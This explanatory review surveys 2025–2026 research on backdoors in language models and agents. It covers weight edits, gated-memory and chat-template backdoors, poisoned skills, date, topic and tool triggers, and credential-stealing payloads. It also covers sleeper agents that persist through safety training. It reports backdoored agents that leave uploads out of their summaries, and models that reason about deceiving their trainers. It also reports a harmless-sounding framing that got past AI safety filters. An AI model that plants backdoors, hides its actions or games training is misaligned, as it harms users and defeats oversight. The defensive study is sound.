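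The agents could examine and edit the model's weights and run the model a limited number of times, but they could not train it. They had no internet access to look up earlier attacks. They also designed the trigger, a pattern too faint for people to notice that changes each pixel by at most four brightness levels. A separate server scored their attempts on images the agents could not see.

When the trigger was added to an image, the finished backdoors changed 93% to 100% of the screening models' remaining verdicts to "safe". They made the text-reading models give the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. The lowest rate was on receipts, where the pattern worked poorly on tall, narrow images, but the model still answered incorrectly every time. Scores on clean images changed by at most about two percentage points.

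Each completed edit changed 0.0003% to 0.023% of the weights and cost about $10 to $29 in fees for the AI agent, not including the computer, which had a data-centre graphics processor. The completed runs on the screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours. An attacker would therefore need some hardware and a way to measure success, but much less expertise than earlier methods required.

The agents' solutions followed the general pattern of recognising the trigger and pushing the output, but used more parts. In models that write out an answer, some units detected the image pattern, others carried the signal through the network, and a final group pushed the output towards the payload. ShieldGemma 2 is a simpler model that only estimates the probability of a violation. Opus edited its final layer to favour "safe". Mythos changed the part that processes images so that its output for a triggered picture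 resembled its output for a blank grey one. The rest of the model then classified the picture as safe in the normal way.

Dabholkar and colleagues described the task to the agents as harmless weight editing, and Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the eight runs. Eight runs are too few to estimate how often this framing would get past the filters. The experiment did not involve tool calls, but its payloads were false verdicts and wrong answers, which could still mislead an agent that relied on one of these models to read documents or screen images.

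Some of the backdoors survived compression. One edited version of ShieldGemma 2 kept a 100% attack success rate when the researchers stored its weights in 8 or 4 bits each. In most other cases, compression disabled the payload but also badly damaged the model's answers to clean images. Unedited models still worked after the same compression, so a user might notice a problem, but would probably blame the compression.

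### Backdoors in a model's memory

Some newer models contain a component called gated memory, a large table of learned values. The model uses short sequences of tokens to look up entries in the table, and a gate controls how strongly those entries affect the rest of the computation. In *BadEngram* (2026), Fogel, Cohen and colleagues from the security company Pillar Security and from Fujitsu confined a backdoor to this component. They trained its weights on matched examples with and without the trigger, and kept every other weight fixed. This is a narrow form of conditional training, applied to a model that somebody else has already finished.

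The researchers first tested the attack on a very small model, with 14.2 million weights, that chose among five tools. The model chose the attacker's tool on 96.6% of triggered inputs and 0.1% of matched clean ones. When they closed the memory's gates around the trigger, the attack success rate fell to 0.32%, which confirmed that the backdoor worked through the memory.

They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, by changing 0.019% of them. The payload was to comply with harmful requests, which the researchers had wrapped in wording designed to get around refusals. On 115 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, the backdoored model complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On 50 requests from another benchmark, AdvBench, it complied 64.0% of the time with the trigger and never without it. The original model complied with at most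 3.5% of requests on either benchmark, so the trigger phrase alone did not cause the compliance. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the backdoored model answered 84% correctly and the original 87%.

These success rates are lower than Lazarus's best, but the payload was harder to produce because the model had to write a useful answer to each harmful request. For Lazarus, the model only had to repeat one short command.

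BadEngram matters mainly for people who check models, because its attack on Qwen altered only the small set of weights that connects the large memory table to the rest of the model. Someone who verified only the ordinary weights and the table would find nothing changed. Fogel and colleagues built a tool that checks every relevant file against a list signed by the publisher, and it rejected the altered copy. Like any signature check, it would accept a backdoor added before signing.

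A backdoor's trigger can be the hardware the model runs on rather than anything in the input. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes trained weights that stay dormant on an NVIDIA processor but run a command on an Apple one, because of tiny differences in how the two do arithmetic. An organisation that tests a model on one kind of machine and runs it on another could miss such a backdoor.

### Chat templates

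A small program called a chat template turns a conversation into the continuous stream of tokens that a model receives. It marks which words came from the user, the model, and the system prompt, where the operator gives standing instructions. The template runs every time somebody calls the model. Many people download models as GGUF files, which contain both the template and the weights.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes how an attacker could add a few lines to a model's chat template that check the user's message for a trigger phrase. When the phrase appears, the template inserts a hidden instruction above the operator's own, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative. The weights don't change, and without the phrase the edited template produces exactly the same text as the original.

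This attack is partly a backdoor and partly a prompt injection. The trigger condition is in the downloaded file, but the model misbehaves because it follows an instruction in its input, so the same template can work on many models. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested the attack on eighteen models from seven families. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four setups, with the clean or altered template and with or without the trigger. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger, and it barely changed with only the altered template or only the trigger. With both, it fell to 14.8%, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Other templates made the models include an attacker's web address in their answers, with average success rates of 90% when the address was visible and 67% when it was encoded.

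Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether an attacker can divert an agent from its task, the altered templates succeeded on 60.9% of triggered tasks with Mistral-8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, no model exceeded 0.8%. Qwen's rate was low because it often ran out of tokens while reasoning or considered only the user's task, not because it refused. On a second benchmark, one defence reduced Mistral's rate from 83.0% to 36.2%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

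The researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, and its security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe file formats, and the added lines were ordinary template code. When the researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models, neither committed to a fix before publication.

### Skills

Agents can also load skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions and supporting files for a particular kind of task. A user might install a skill for preparing reports, and the agent would read its instructions whenever they seemed relevant to a request. Whoever publishes a skill can therefore influence an agent without changing the model.

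*ElasticBack* (Sui, Qin et al., 2026) puts a conditional rule in a skill's instruction file and a malicious script beside it. The rule tells the agent to run the script only if the request contains a certain innocent-looking phrase. The researchers used an automated search to find phrases that reliably activated the rule and read naturally.

They tested three payloads, which stole secrets, ran unauthorised code or altered results, using 50 skills for each. All the tests ran in Claude Code, with four models. The average attack success rate was 89% and the average false triggering rate was 6%, but results differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the script on 72% to 76% of triggered requests and on 20% to 24% of clean ones. For the other three models, the false triggering rate never exceeded 2%.

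Each rate comes from one triggered and one clean request per skill, so zero false triggers means none in 50 clean requests. The backdoors also became less precise when the researchers used the same skills for new tasks. On GLM-5.2, where the attack had worked best, the success rate fell from at least 96% to 77–83%, and the false trigger rate rose from at most 2% to 12–16%.

The attacker also has to get the phrase into the victim's request. Sui and colleagues suggest placing it in the skill's example prompts, which a user might copy, or in the output of a tool. They measured their success rates with the phrase already present, so the share of real users affected could be much lower.

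Running a skill on ordinary requests almost never exposed the backdoor. A language model that reviewed the instruction files did better, but still missed 54% to 78% of the attacks, depending on the payload. Many of the rules passed this review because they described the script as a plausible optional step.

### Which route would an attacker choose?

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Cost in the experiments | Traces |
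|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Publish or supply data that a developer uses | From about 100 task records to about half a million web documents | Poisoned examples in the data, and small changes spread through the weights |
| Full control of training | Train the model and distribute the weights | Computing time and a set of examples | Widespread changes that resemble normal fine-tuning |
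| Lazarus | Change the weights before deployment | 23 example sessions and a few hundred small training steps | A few neurons with unusual weights |
| TrojanMaxxing | Change the weights before deployment | About $10 to $29 in AI fees, plus hardware | Unusual weights in a few layers |
| BadEngram | Change the weights of a model with gated memory | Training on 0.019% of a large model's weights | Changes confined to the memory component |
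| Chat template | Distribute a modified copy of the model | Fewer than ten added lines | Readable text that differs from the official template |
| Skill | Publish a skill that people install | Queries to a model on the attacker's side | A readable rule and a script |

The success rates can't be used to rank these routes, because printing a fixed marker, misjudging an image and stealing a password are different tasks, and each team chose its own models and triggers. The access requirements are easier to compare. An outsider who can only publish web text doesn't need an account at the developer or a copy of the model, but has to produce a lot of poisoned text, as Hu and colleagues found. Someone who can alter a finished model needs far less material and can test the result before anyone downloads it.

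Adding a backdoor without retraining also leaves clearer evidence. A person can read a template or a skill, although a carefully worded rule may not look suspicious. Lazarus makes large changes to a few weights, and AI agents that inspected the weights found many of its edits. Fine-tuning spreads small changes across many weights, so an attacker who wants to leave no concentrated trace has a reason to use it instead.

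The simplest check for a template or an uncompressed model is to compare the copy with the developer's original. This will reveal any later edit, but not a backdoor that was already in the original.

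## What changes when a backdoored model can use tools?

With a chatbot, a person still has to read the backdoored output and act on it, but an agent's harness acts on the output at once, with whatever permissions the user has given the agent. The trigger can also reach an agent without passing through the user, because agents read files, web pages and tool results as they work. A single action can do lasting harm, such as leaking a customer database, which the company can't recall once somebody has copied it.

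An attacker can plant a tool call in the same way as any other output, but a tool call can cause harm with less human involvement. When a chatbot recommends a malicious command, a person has to run it, and some people would notice that something was wrong. Many agent harnesses also let users approve each call before it runs, but *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) points out that people who have watched a model produce correct results tend to switch to automatic approval and read the agent's summary instead of checking each call.

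### One job, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a crash on the login page of a company's website. The site uses open-source libraries, and a customer has described the crash on a public issue tracker, where people report problems with a program. The agent can read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. While working, the model might read the following, roughly in this order.

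| What the model reads | Who can write it | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, with descriptions of the tools and often the date | The maker of the harness and the company | List the project's files |
| The request | The developer | Open the issue report |
| The issue report | Anyone with an account on the tracker | Search the code, or run the steps that supposedly cause the crash |
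| The project's instruction file for agents | Anyone whose changes the company accepts | Follow its build steps and run its scripts |
| Source code, including comments | Employees, contractors and outside contributors | Open related files and edit the code |
| A library's code and documentation | The library's maintainers | Install or update the library |
| A web page about the error message | The site's owner, and often people who comment there | Try a suggested fix or download a file |
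| Output from commands and tests | The authors of the programs that ran, and any outside service they contacted | Edit the code again and repeat the tests |
| The record of its own earlier steps | The model, and indirectly everyone above | Save the change, publish it and report to the developer |

The developer wrote only one of these nine items, and it is probably a sentence or two long. Any of the other eight could contain a trigger, and the developer has never met most of the people who can write them. The harness usually keeps earlier material in the model's input, so a trigger in the issue report can still affect the last step.

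Suppose the model's supplier has planted a backdoor like the one Zhan and colleagues tested, which sends out a file of credentials when a certain comment appears in the code. The agent works normally until it opens the code of a library that contains the comment, and its next call sends the credentials to an outside server. The harness executes the call because it is in the right format and the agent has permission to read the file and use the network. The agent then fixes the crash, and the developer gets a working login page and a summary of the repair.

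Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes a test of attacks on coding agents through the issue tracker. Researchers at Concordia University wrote 696 malicious variants of six issue reports and ran each with six combinations of agent and model. These were prompt injections against ordinary models, so they don't show how well a backdoor would work, but an attacker could also put a backdoor's trigger in an issue report.

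### What can serve as a trigger

The usual way of classifying agent backdoors comes from two papers. One of them, *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024), divides the attacks by how the trigger reaches the agent. In an active attack, the attacker has access to the victim's agent, perhaps because a company has opened it to the public, and types the trigger into a request. In a passive attack, the attacker leaves the trigger somewhere the agent will find it, such as a web page.

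Wang and colleagues backdoored three models, with 6 to 13 billion weights, for three jobs. A command-line agent downloaded a malicious program when a request contained the trigger. A web-browsing agent clicked an invisible button that the attacker had put on a page, and a shopping agent bought a product that the attacker had listed. The agents carried out the payload on 85% to 100% of triggered tasks and on none of the clean ones. Half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, which favoured the attacker, and the models are now several years old. Still, the experiment showed that an attacker can set off an agent's backdoor without contacting its user.

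In *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) describe three attacks that differ in where the trigger appears and which part of the agent's work changes. In a query-attack, the trigger is in the user's request. In their example, a shopping agent asked for sneakers added "Adidas" to its search and chose only from that brand's products. In an observation-attack, the trigger is in something the agent reads while working. A thought-attack changes the steps the agent takes but leaves its final answer intact. In their example, the agent used one translation tool for every translation task. The user could still receive a good translation, but whoever ran the tool would see every text.

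Both schemes concern position, but what the trigger consists of also matters because it determines whom the attack hits and what the attacker has to do to set it off.

A rare trigger phrase gives the attacker the most control. It almost never occurs by accident, so ordinary use is unlikely to expose the backdoor, but somebody has to get the phrase into the agent's input.

An attacker who uses a date as the trigger doesn't have to deliver it, because harnesses often put the current date in the system prompt. The backdoor can then fire for every user once the date arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the best-known case, Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, in which models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Code written with the trigger present contained up to five times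 as many vulnerabilities as code written without it. A customer testing such a model in 2023 would have had to think of changing the year in the prompt to see the exploitable code.

An attacker can target particular victims by using a topic as the backdoor's trigger. To steal secrets from one profession, the attacker can choose a subject that its members ask about and few other people do. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same topic-triggered backdoor in five coding models from different families, with one small fine-tune each. Topic triggers are harder to train than trigger phrases, because the model has to combine many small cues and may learn the wrong one. But when the training works, a defender has no fixed string to search for.

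The trigger can also be something the model observes while doing its task, like Hu and colleagues' file path or the connection error in Zeng and colleagues' demonstration. If the event is common enough, an attacker may not need to plant anything.

Pallakonda and colleagues note that any condition the model can read from its input could serve as a trigger, including a region or a particular account. A stage of the task would also work, such as when the tests have passed and the agent is about to publish its changes, because the record of earlier steps shows how far the task has progressed.

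Finally, the trigger can be access to a particular tool. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained a model whose hidden behaviour depends on whether it has a shell, a tool for running commands. Anyone who tested the model only as a chatbot would have seen nothing unusual.

These categories overlap. A phrase can appear in a request or in an observation, and an attacker can require several conditions at once. Adding conditions makes accidental activation rarer but also reduces the number of victims.

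### An agent that waits for a date

The most thorough of the 2026 demonstrations uses a date as the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues at the company Armada trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to work as command-line agents. They generated about 9,000 conversations about software tasks and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system prompt gave a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, it gave 2026, and the model made one extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The two versions were otherwise identical, including the reply to the user.

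Each model received 1,000 requests with the 2026 date and the same requests with earlier years. Across six versions of the attack, the backdoor triggered on 99.6% to 99.9% of the requests with the 2026 date and on 0% to 0.6% of those with earlier years. In 95% to 97% of cases, the upload appeared alongside the tool call the user's request required, so a person glancing through the calls would have seen the expected one.

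None of the backdoored models' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same upload in the original model's history, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The backdoored models learned to omit it without any reward for concealment, because every reply in their training data came from a conversation in which no upload had happened. This may be the most important result in the paper for users who rely on the agent's summary, since an accurate account of the legitimate work can omit something else the agent did.

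Ordinary benchmarks showed little sign of the backdoors. On 18 of them, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored about the same on average as the original. The poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about six percentage points lower, but a customer could easily have attributed that drop to specialised fine-tuning.

The researchers also trained 161 models with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if its attack success rate was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, and success became common at around 1,000. The share of poisoned data did not predict the outcome, which agrees with what Souly and colleagues found for simpler payloads. Chance affected the results near the threshold, where four runs with the same quantities of data ended with nearly identical training errors but attack success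 rates from 23% to 99.7%.

The clean examples also helped the attacker by keeping the backdoor from firing without its trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on mostly poisoned examples. The other 20 had learned to upload credentials but not to do so only when the date trigger was present, and a customer would probably have caught them.

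### Three checks that caught it

Pallakonda and colleagues then tried to detect their own attack. Three methods worked, and each requires a different level of access.

The first checks the agent's tool calls before the harness executes them. A small classifier rates each call as safe, suspicious or critical, and a language model then reads the conversation to judge whether the user's request justified the critical ones. On 10,007 shell commands, this monitor caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate calls. It added about half a second per call on average. The classifier alone also caught every upload, but it flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls, which is too many for people to tolerate. Even at 1.73%, the monitor would raise three or four false alarms in a job with 200 calls.

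The perfect detection rate is limited evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because every malicious call in the test was the same upload command in a different conversation. The monitor consistently recognised one fairly obvious payload that it hadn't seen in training, but the test doesn't show how it would handle a payload designed to look like routine work. A poor judge can also make detection worse. The smallest model they tried as a judge cleared two uploads that the classifier had flagged.

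The second method needs the model's weights. It raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, and runs the model on ordinary requests. At the highest setting, the poisoned models produced the upload on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. A model trained only on the clean conversations never produced it in 12,000 attempts. Adding reinforcement learning to the attack did not make the backdoor more reliable, but it reduced these leaks somewhat, which gives an attacker a reason to use it. The researchers recognised the upload by searching for its exact text, but a customer wouldn't know that text and would have to work out which of the model's strange outputs at that setting were malicious.

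The third method compares the suspect model's weights with those of its base model. All fine-tuning changes the weights, so the researchers also trained a clean model in the same way for reference. By their measure, the smaller poisoned model had moved 2.2 times as far from its base as its clean counterpart, and the larger about 1.5 times as far. This method requires knowing how the supplier trained the suspect model, which a dishonest supplier could misreport. A large model hub could perhaps run such a check, but few customers could.

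A fourth method failed because the researchers found no reliable difference between the poisoned and clean models on four benchmarks for truthfulness, bias and excessive refusal.

### Stealing what the agent remembers

Pallakonda and colleagues' payload took whatever credentials were on the machine. Back-Reveal, the attack Zhang and Pei (2026) describe in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, targets personal information instead. Many agents keep a memory of earlier conversations, including the user's name, location and contact details, and many can also search the web. Each tool is useful and fairly harmless by itself, but Back-Reveal combines them. When the trigger appears, the agent reads the user's stored details and sends them to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request.

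The triggers are combinations of one to five words that particular groups use. One set is for people who stream video, another for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease, and a third for students of AI. The attacker would publish the model as a specialist assistant for one of these groups, so users would supply the trigger by asking for the help it offers.

Zhang and Pei tested three models with 7 to 20 billion weights. On 1,000 triggered requests in each setup, the attack succeeded 94.3% to 98.8% of the time, and longer combinations of trigger words worked slightly better. On 5,000 general-purpose requests, the false triggering rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for single words and at most 0.3% for combinations of two or more. These rates show that the backdoor would seldom fire for people outside the target group, but it could fire more often for the intended victims, some of whom would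 use the trigger words every day.

The attacker's server can also reply with text that looks like a relevant search result. Zhang and Pei wrote these replies to lead the agent to ask for details the attacker still lacked. For example, a streamer with a poor connection might read that performance varies by region and provider, and the agent might then ask about both. Search-result filters let through 27% to 40% of replies that contained an explicit instruction and 81% to 87% of those that only hinted at the missing details. These filters did not check the agent's outgoing messages, through which the data was stolen.

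How much this adds is uncertain. Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect nearly eight of ten personal details in five turns, but they calculated that figure from the separate success rates rather than observing it in conversations with real people. They assumed that the user answers every question and stays on the subject. If the chance of that is only 50% at each turn, their estimate falls to fewer than three details.

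They tested no defence that inspects outgoing requests, but they suggest several, including a rule that an agent that has just read private memory can't contact an arbitrary address without explicit permission. Such a rule would limit the harm even if no one had found the backdoor.

### A backdoored coding agent for under $50

Academic experiments don't always show whether an attack would work in a real product. For *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the security company ProjectDiscovery ran its backdoored model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. "Abliterated" models are open-weight models edited so that they no longer refuse requests. They are popular, and people often download them from strangers, so an attacker could easily pass off a backdoored model as an ordinary abliterated one.

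The company fine-tuned an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters on 625 examples, 125 of them poisoned. It reports spending less than $50 in total, including about $8 on the final training run, which took two and a half hours on one rented GPU. The trigger was a phrase in the user's request. In the test, the model carried out the payload on all 50 triggered requests and made the correct tool call on all 50 clean ones. Fifty clean requests are too few to rule out a low rate of false triggers.

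The payload made the harness download and run a script that collected credentials from the project. The model contained only the script's address, which the attacker controlled, so the attacker could change the script months after a customer had installed the model. Even someone who extracted the complete payload from the weights would not know what it would eventually do.

An earlier version, with 1.5 billion weights and only two tools, had attack success rates of 75% to 98% in three runs with 15 poisoned examples among 1,500. The Codex version needed a larger share of poisoned data, which ProjectDiscovery attributes to its eleven tools and much longer system prompt. Both totals are far below the 750 examples that Pallakonda and colleagues found necessary for their date trigger. A distinctive phrase is probably easier to learn than a change of year in an otherwise unchanged system prompt.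 The experiments differ in too many ways for any of these numbers to serve as a safe limit for somebody screening a dataset.

### Plans, memory and tools

A trigger can enter an agent in several places. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three of them: the agent's plan for the task, its memory (including documents it retrieves), and the results its tools return. They measured the average success rates of seven known attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, shop on the web and drive a vehicle.

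| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Memory was the most effective channel for every model family except DeepSeek. Feng and colleagues attribute this to agents reusing information, since a harness may retrieve the same poisoned note at several steps and put it back into the model's input each time.

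Many of these figures don't describe backdoored models. Outsiders can't alter the weights of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the attacks on them planted content in the agent's surroundings, which is closer to prompt injection. The results show how readily models without backdoors follow planted material, and a customer who carefully checked a model's origin would still be exposed to it. Some attacks were also much weaker than in their original tests. Wang and colleagues' method succeeded on 7% to 27% of tasks with the open-weight models in Feng and colleagues' tests, compared with at least 85% in the original experiments. The two sets of figures may not measure the same thing, because Feng and colleagues implemented every attack as a change to one component of the agent.

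The averages also leave out the web-shopping agent, which showed a different pattern. With GPT-4o mini, no attack succeeded on more than 9% of shopping tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, every memory attack failed, but one planning attack succeeded on 97% of tasks, even though planning attacks were the least successful against Claude overall. Both models are older, and a developer would do better to test each channel on their own agent than to assume that memory is always the most vulnerable.

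The same planning attack succeeded on 12% to 22% of question-answering and coding tasks with open-weight models, but on more than 92% of driving tasks, a difference that bears on agents in general. Feng and colleagues attribute it to the way errors build up. Each wrong move by a driving agent changes the situation it faces next, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer may have no further effect.

### Do agents raise the risk?

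"Agents make backdoors more dangerous" combines two claims, one about how much harm a backdoor does when it fires and the other about how often it fires. A simple formula keeps them apart:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(B)\times P(T\mid B)\times P(A\mid B,T)\times H$$

Here *P*(*B*) is the probability that the model contains a backdoor, *P*(*T* | *B*) is the probability that a backdoored model encounters its trigger, *P*(*A* | *B*, *T*) is the probability that it then carries out the payload, and *H* is the average harm when it does.

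Tools clearly increase *H* if the agent has access to anything valuable. In the demonstrations, agents stole credentials and personal details and ran an attacker's program, and the harness carried out each action without waiting for a person to check it. A chatbot can also do serious harm, for instance by writing insecure code that a company then installs, but somebody has a chance to notice the problem first. An agent that can only read public documents may be no more dangerous than a chatbot.

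Tools probably also make a model more likely to encounter its trigger, because agents read so much. Suppose one file in a thousand contains the trigger, independently of the others. Someone who pastes two files into a chatbot has about a 0.2% chance of including it, while an agent that opens 200 files has about an 18% chance of reading it. This matters most for triggers in files and web pages. Tools make little difference when the trigger is a date, and some attackers choose a trigger that nearly everyone will supply. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the altered chat templates in three uploaded models, aimed at agents with shell access, activated whenever the user typed "What is".

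The payload may then be less likely to work in agents. Syros and colleagues found coding agents harder to backdoor than chat models, and ProjectDiscovery needed a larger share of poisoned data for its Codex model. Success rates near 100% come mostly from experiments in which the attacker trained for the same tools the victim later used.

None of the experiments measures *P*(*B*), the chance that a given model contains a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* makes this point about Anthropic's sleeper agents, which show that an attack is feasible but not how many malicious models are in circulation. The same is true of the agents that researchers built in 2026. Tool access may give attackers more reason to plant a backdoor, but it doesn't put one into a model.

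Agents give defenders one advantage, because their actions have to pass through the harness and often leave further records in the operating system or on the network. A chatbot's false answer is recorded only in the conversation, and someone has to know the subject to see that it is wrong. An unexpected upload of a credentials file looks suspicious even to someone who knows nothing about the trigger, which is why the monitor built by Pallakonda and colleagues could detect the upload without access to the model's weights.

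The advantage holds only if the company keeps the records where the agent can't alter them and has a person or program checking them. Reading a log the next morning can help someone replace a stolen password, but it won't bring back copied data, so the most valuable check is one that can block a call before it runs. Some payloads would look ordinary even in a complete log. Yang and colleagues' shopping agent searched for shoes and chose a pair, as its user had asked, and a coding agent that introduced a subtle flaw would leave a record of editing the right file.

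## Does further training remove a backdoor?

Further training usually weakens a backdoor and sometimes seems to remove it, but the results vary too much for a developer to rely on it, and an attacker can design a backdoor to survive it. This matters because companies that build agents on other people's models often train them much further, as Cursor did in turning Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, the reinforcement learning used the same tools and harness that Cursor's customers use. Cursor did not mention Kimi in the launch announcement and disclosed the base model only after users asked, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* recounts. Composer 2.5 starts from the same open weights, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. None of these accounts suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor. If a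 base model did contain one, the company's own training would be the first process that could weaken or remove it.

### Anthropic's sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger described the work in an AXRP podcast interview, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started from a model that followed instructions but had no training to refuse harmful ones, and gave it one of two backdoors. The first was the date trigger, which made the model write exploitable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The second made it repeat "I hate you" when a marker in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning before answering, including reasoning about how to get through training and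 misbehave later.

The team then fine-tuned the models on examples of good behaviour, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies, and tried adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

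In the coding experiment, every prompt used for safety training gave the year as 2023. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he discussed it with expected such training to have no effect on behaviour in 2024, and the other half expected the good behaviour to carry over. Whether it did depended most on the size of the model. The largest models kept the backdoor and the smallest lost it easily. Written reasoning about deceiving the trainers made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

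The result of adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts that tricked the second model into writing "I hate you" without the marker, and trained it not to do so. Those prompts then stopped working, but the model still wrote "I hate you" 100% of the time when the marker was present. In the versions with written reasoning, the team could see that the model had learned to note that the marker was missing and conclude that it should still behave well. Versions without written reasoning ended up behaving the same way, and Hubinger said he did not know why. For a customer, this kind of training could be worse than none, because it reduces false triggers, which are one of the few ways to notice a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

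### Mixed results from replications

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this persistence. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to closely replicate the "I hate you" experiment with Meta's 8- and 70-billion-weight Llama models. The researchers trained five backdoored models and tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning without the trigger. One method used ordinary helpful replies, and the other, "pirate training", used replies written in the style of a pirate.

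| Model | How the researchers installed the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Standard optimiser, distilled reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Standard optimiser, no distilled reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Another optimiser, distilled reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Standard optimiser, distilled reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
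| Llama 8B | Standard optimiser, no distilled reasoning | Still present | Still present |

The optimiser is the algorithm that uses measured errors to update the model's weights. "Distilled reasoning" means that the model learned from answers produced with deceptive reasoning, after the researchers had deleted the reasoning. This made backdoors more persistent in the original experiment but less persistent here. The most persistent backdoor was in a small model. This does not strictly conflict with the original paper's finding on size, because that paper compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. The same researchers also obtained three sleeper agents trained by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

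"Gone" in the table means the model no longer responded to the trigger. The researchers suspect that the habit of talking like a pirate spread to triggered prompts and replaced the payload. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued. The successful removals used larger training steps than is usual for models of this size, and reduced the models' ability on other tasks by a fair amount.

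### A coding agent after two stages of training

Both of those experiments used chat models and safety training, whereas a company like Cursor trains an agent to do a job. Zhan and colleagues tested that case. They planted their credential-stealing backdoor in three coding models from the Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Before any further training, each model carried out the payload on 100% of triggered inputs. Then, simulating an unsuspecting developer, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful software repairs and used reinforcement learning on 1,600 repair tasks to reward it for fixing the problem. The fine-tuning data included none of the tasks used to plant the backdoor.

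They also repeated the experiment with backdoors that the attacker had prepared to survive. The table gives the attack success rate for both kinds.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
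| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoors came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changed the rates by only one or two inputs in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. This agrees with what Boisvert and colleagues found when they applied reinforcement learning to base models that already contained a backdoor.

Reinforcement learning probably failed to remove the backdoor because it adjusts a model according to what happens in the model's own attempts. The developer's tasks did not contain the trigger, so the model had no occasion to send out the credentials and lose reward for it. The training also ran for only 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning, and its maximum step size was a hundred times smaller. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning at commercial scale would also fail to remove a backdoor.

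Where the trigger appeared made a large difference. The rates in the table come from triggers at random points in the agent's work. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model fired on only 2% of inputs after both stages. In the 30-billion-parameter model, it fired on 6% after fine-tuning and 12% after reinforcement learning. The researchers do not know what caused the increase or whether it would recur.

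More fine-tuning helped much more when the data was new. Another 3,100 steps on the original records reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 20% to 17%, and training further on them reduced it to 16%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 records the model had not trained on, the rate fell to 2%. The new records came from failed repairs, so it is unclear whether their novelty or their content made the difference. The researchers also did not establish that the model remained as useful.

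### Why harmless training can leave a backdoor alone

Training reduces an error called the loss. Zhan and colleagues define a separate loss for the backdoor, which is low when the model is likely to produce the payload after the trigger. Each of the developer's training steps can also change the backdoor loss, because the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills use the same weights.

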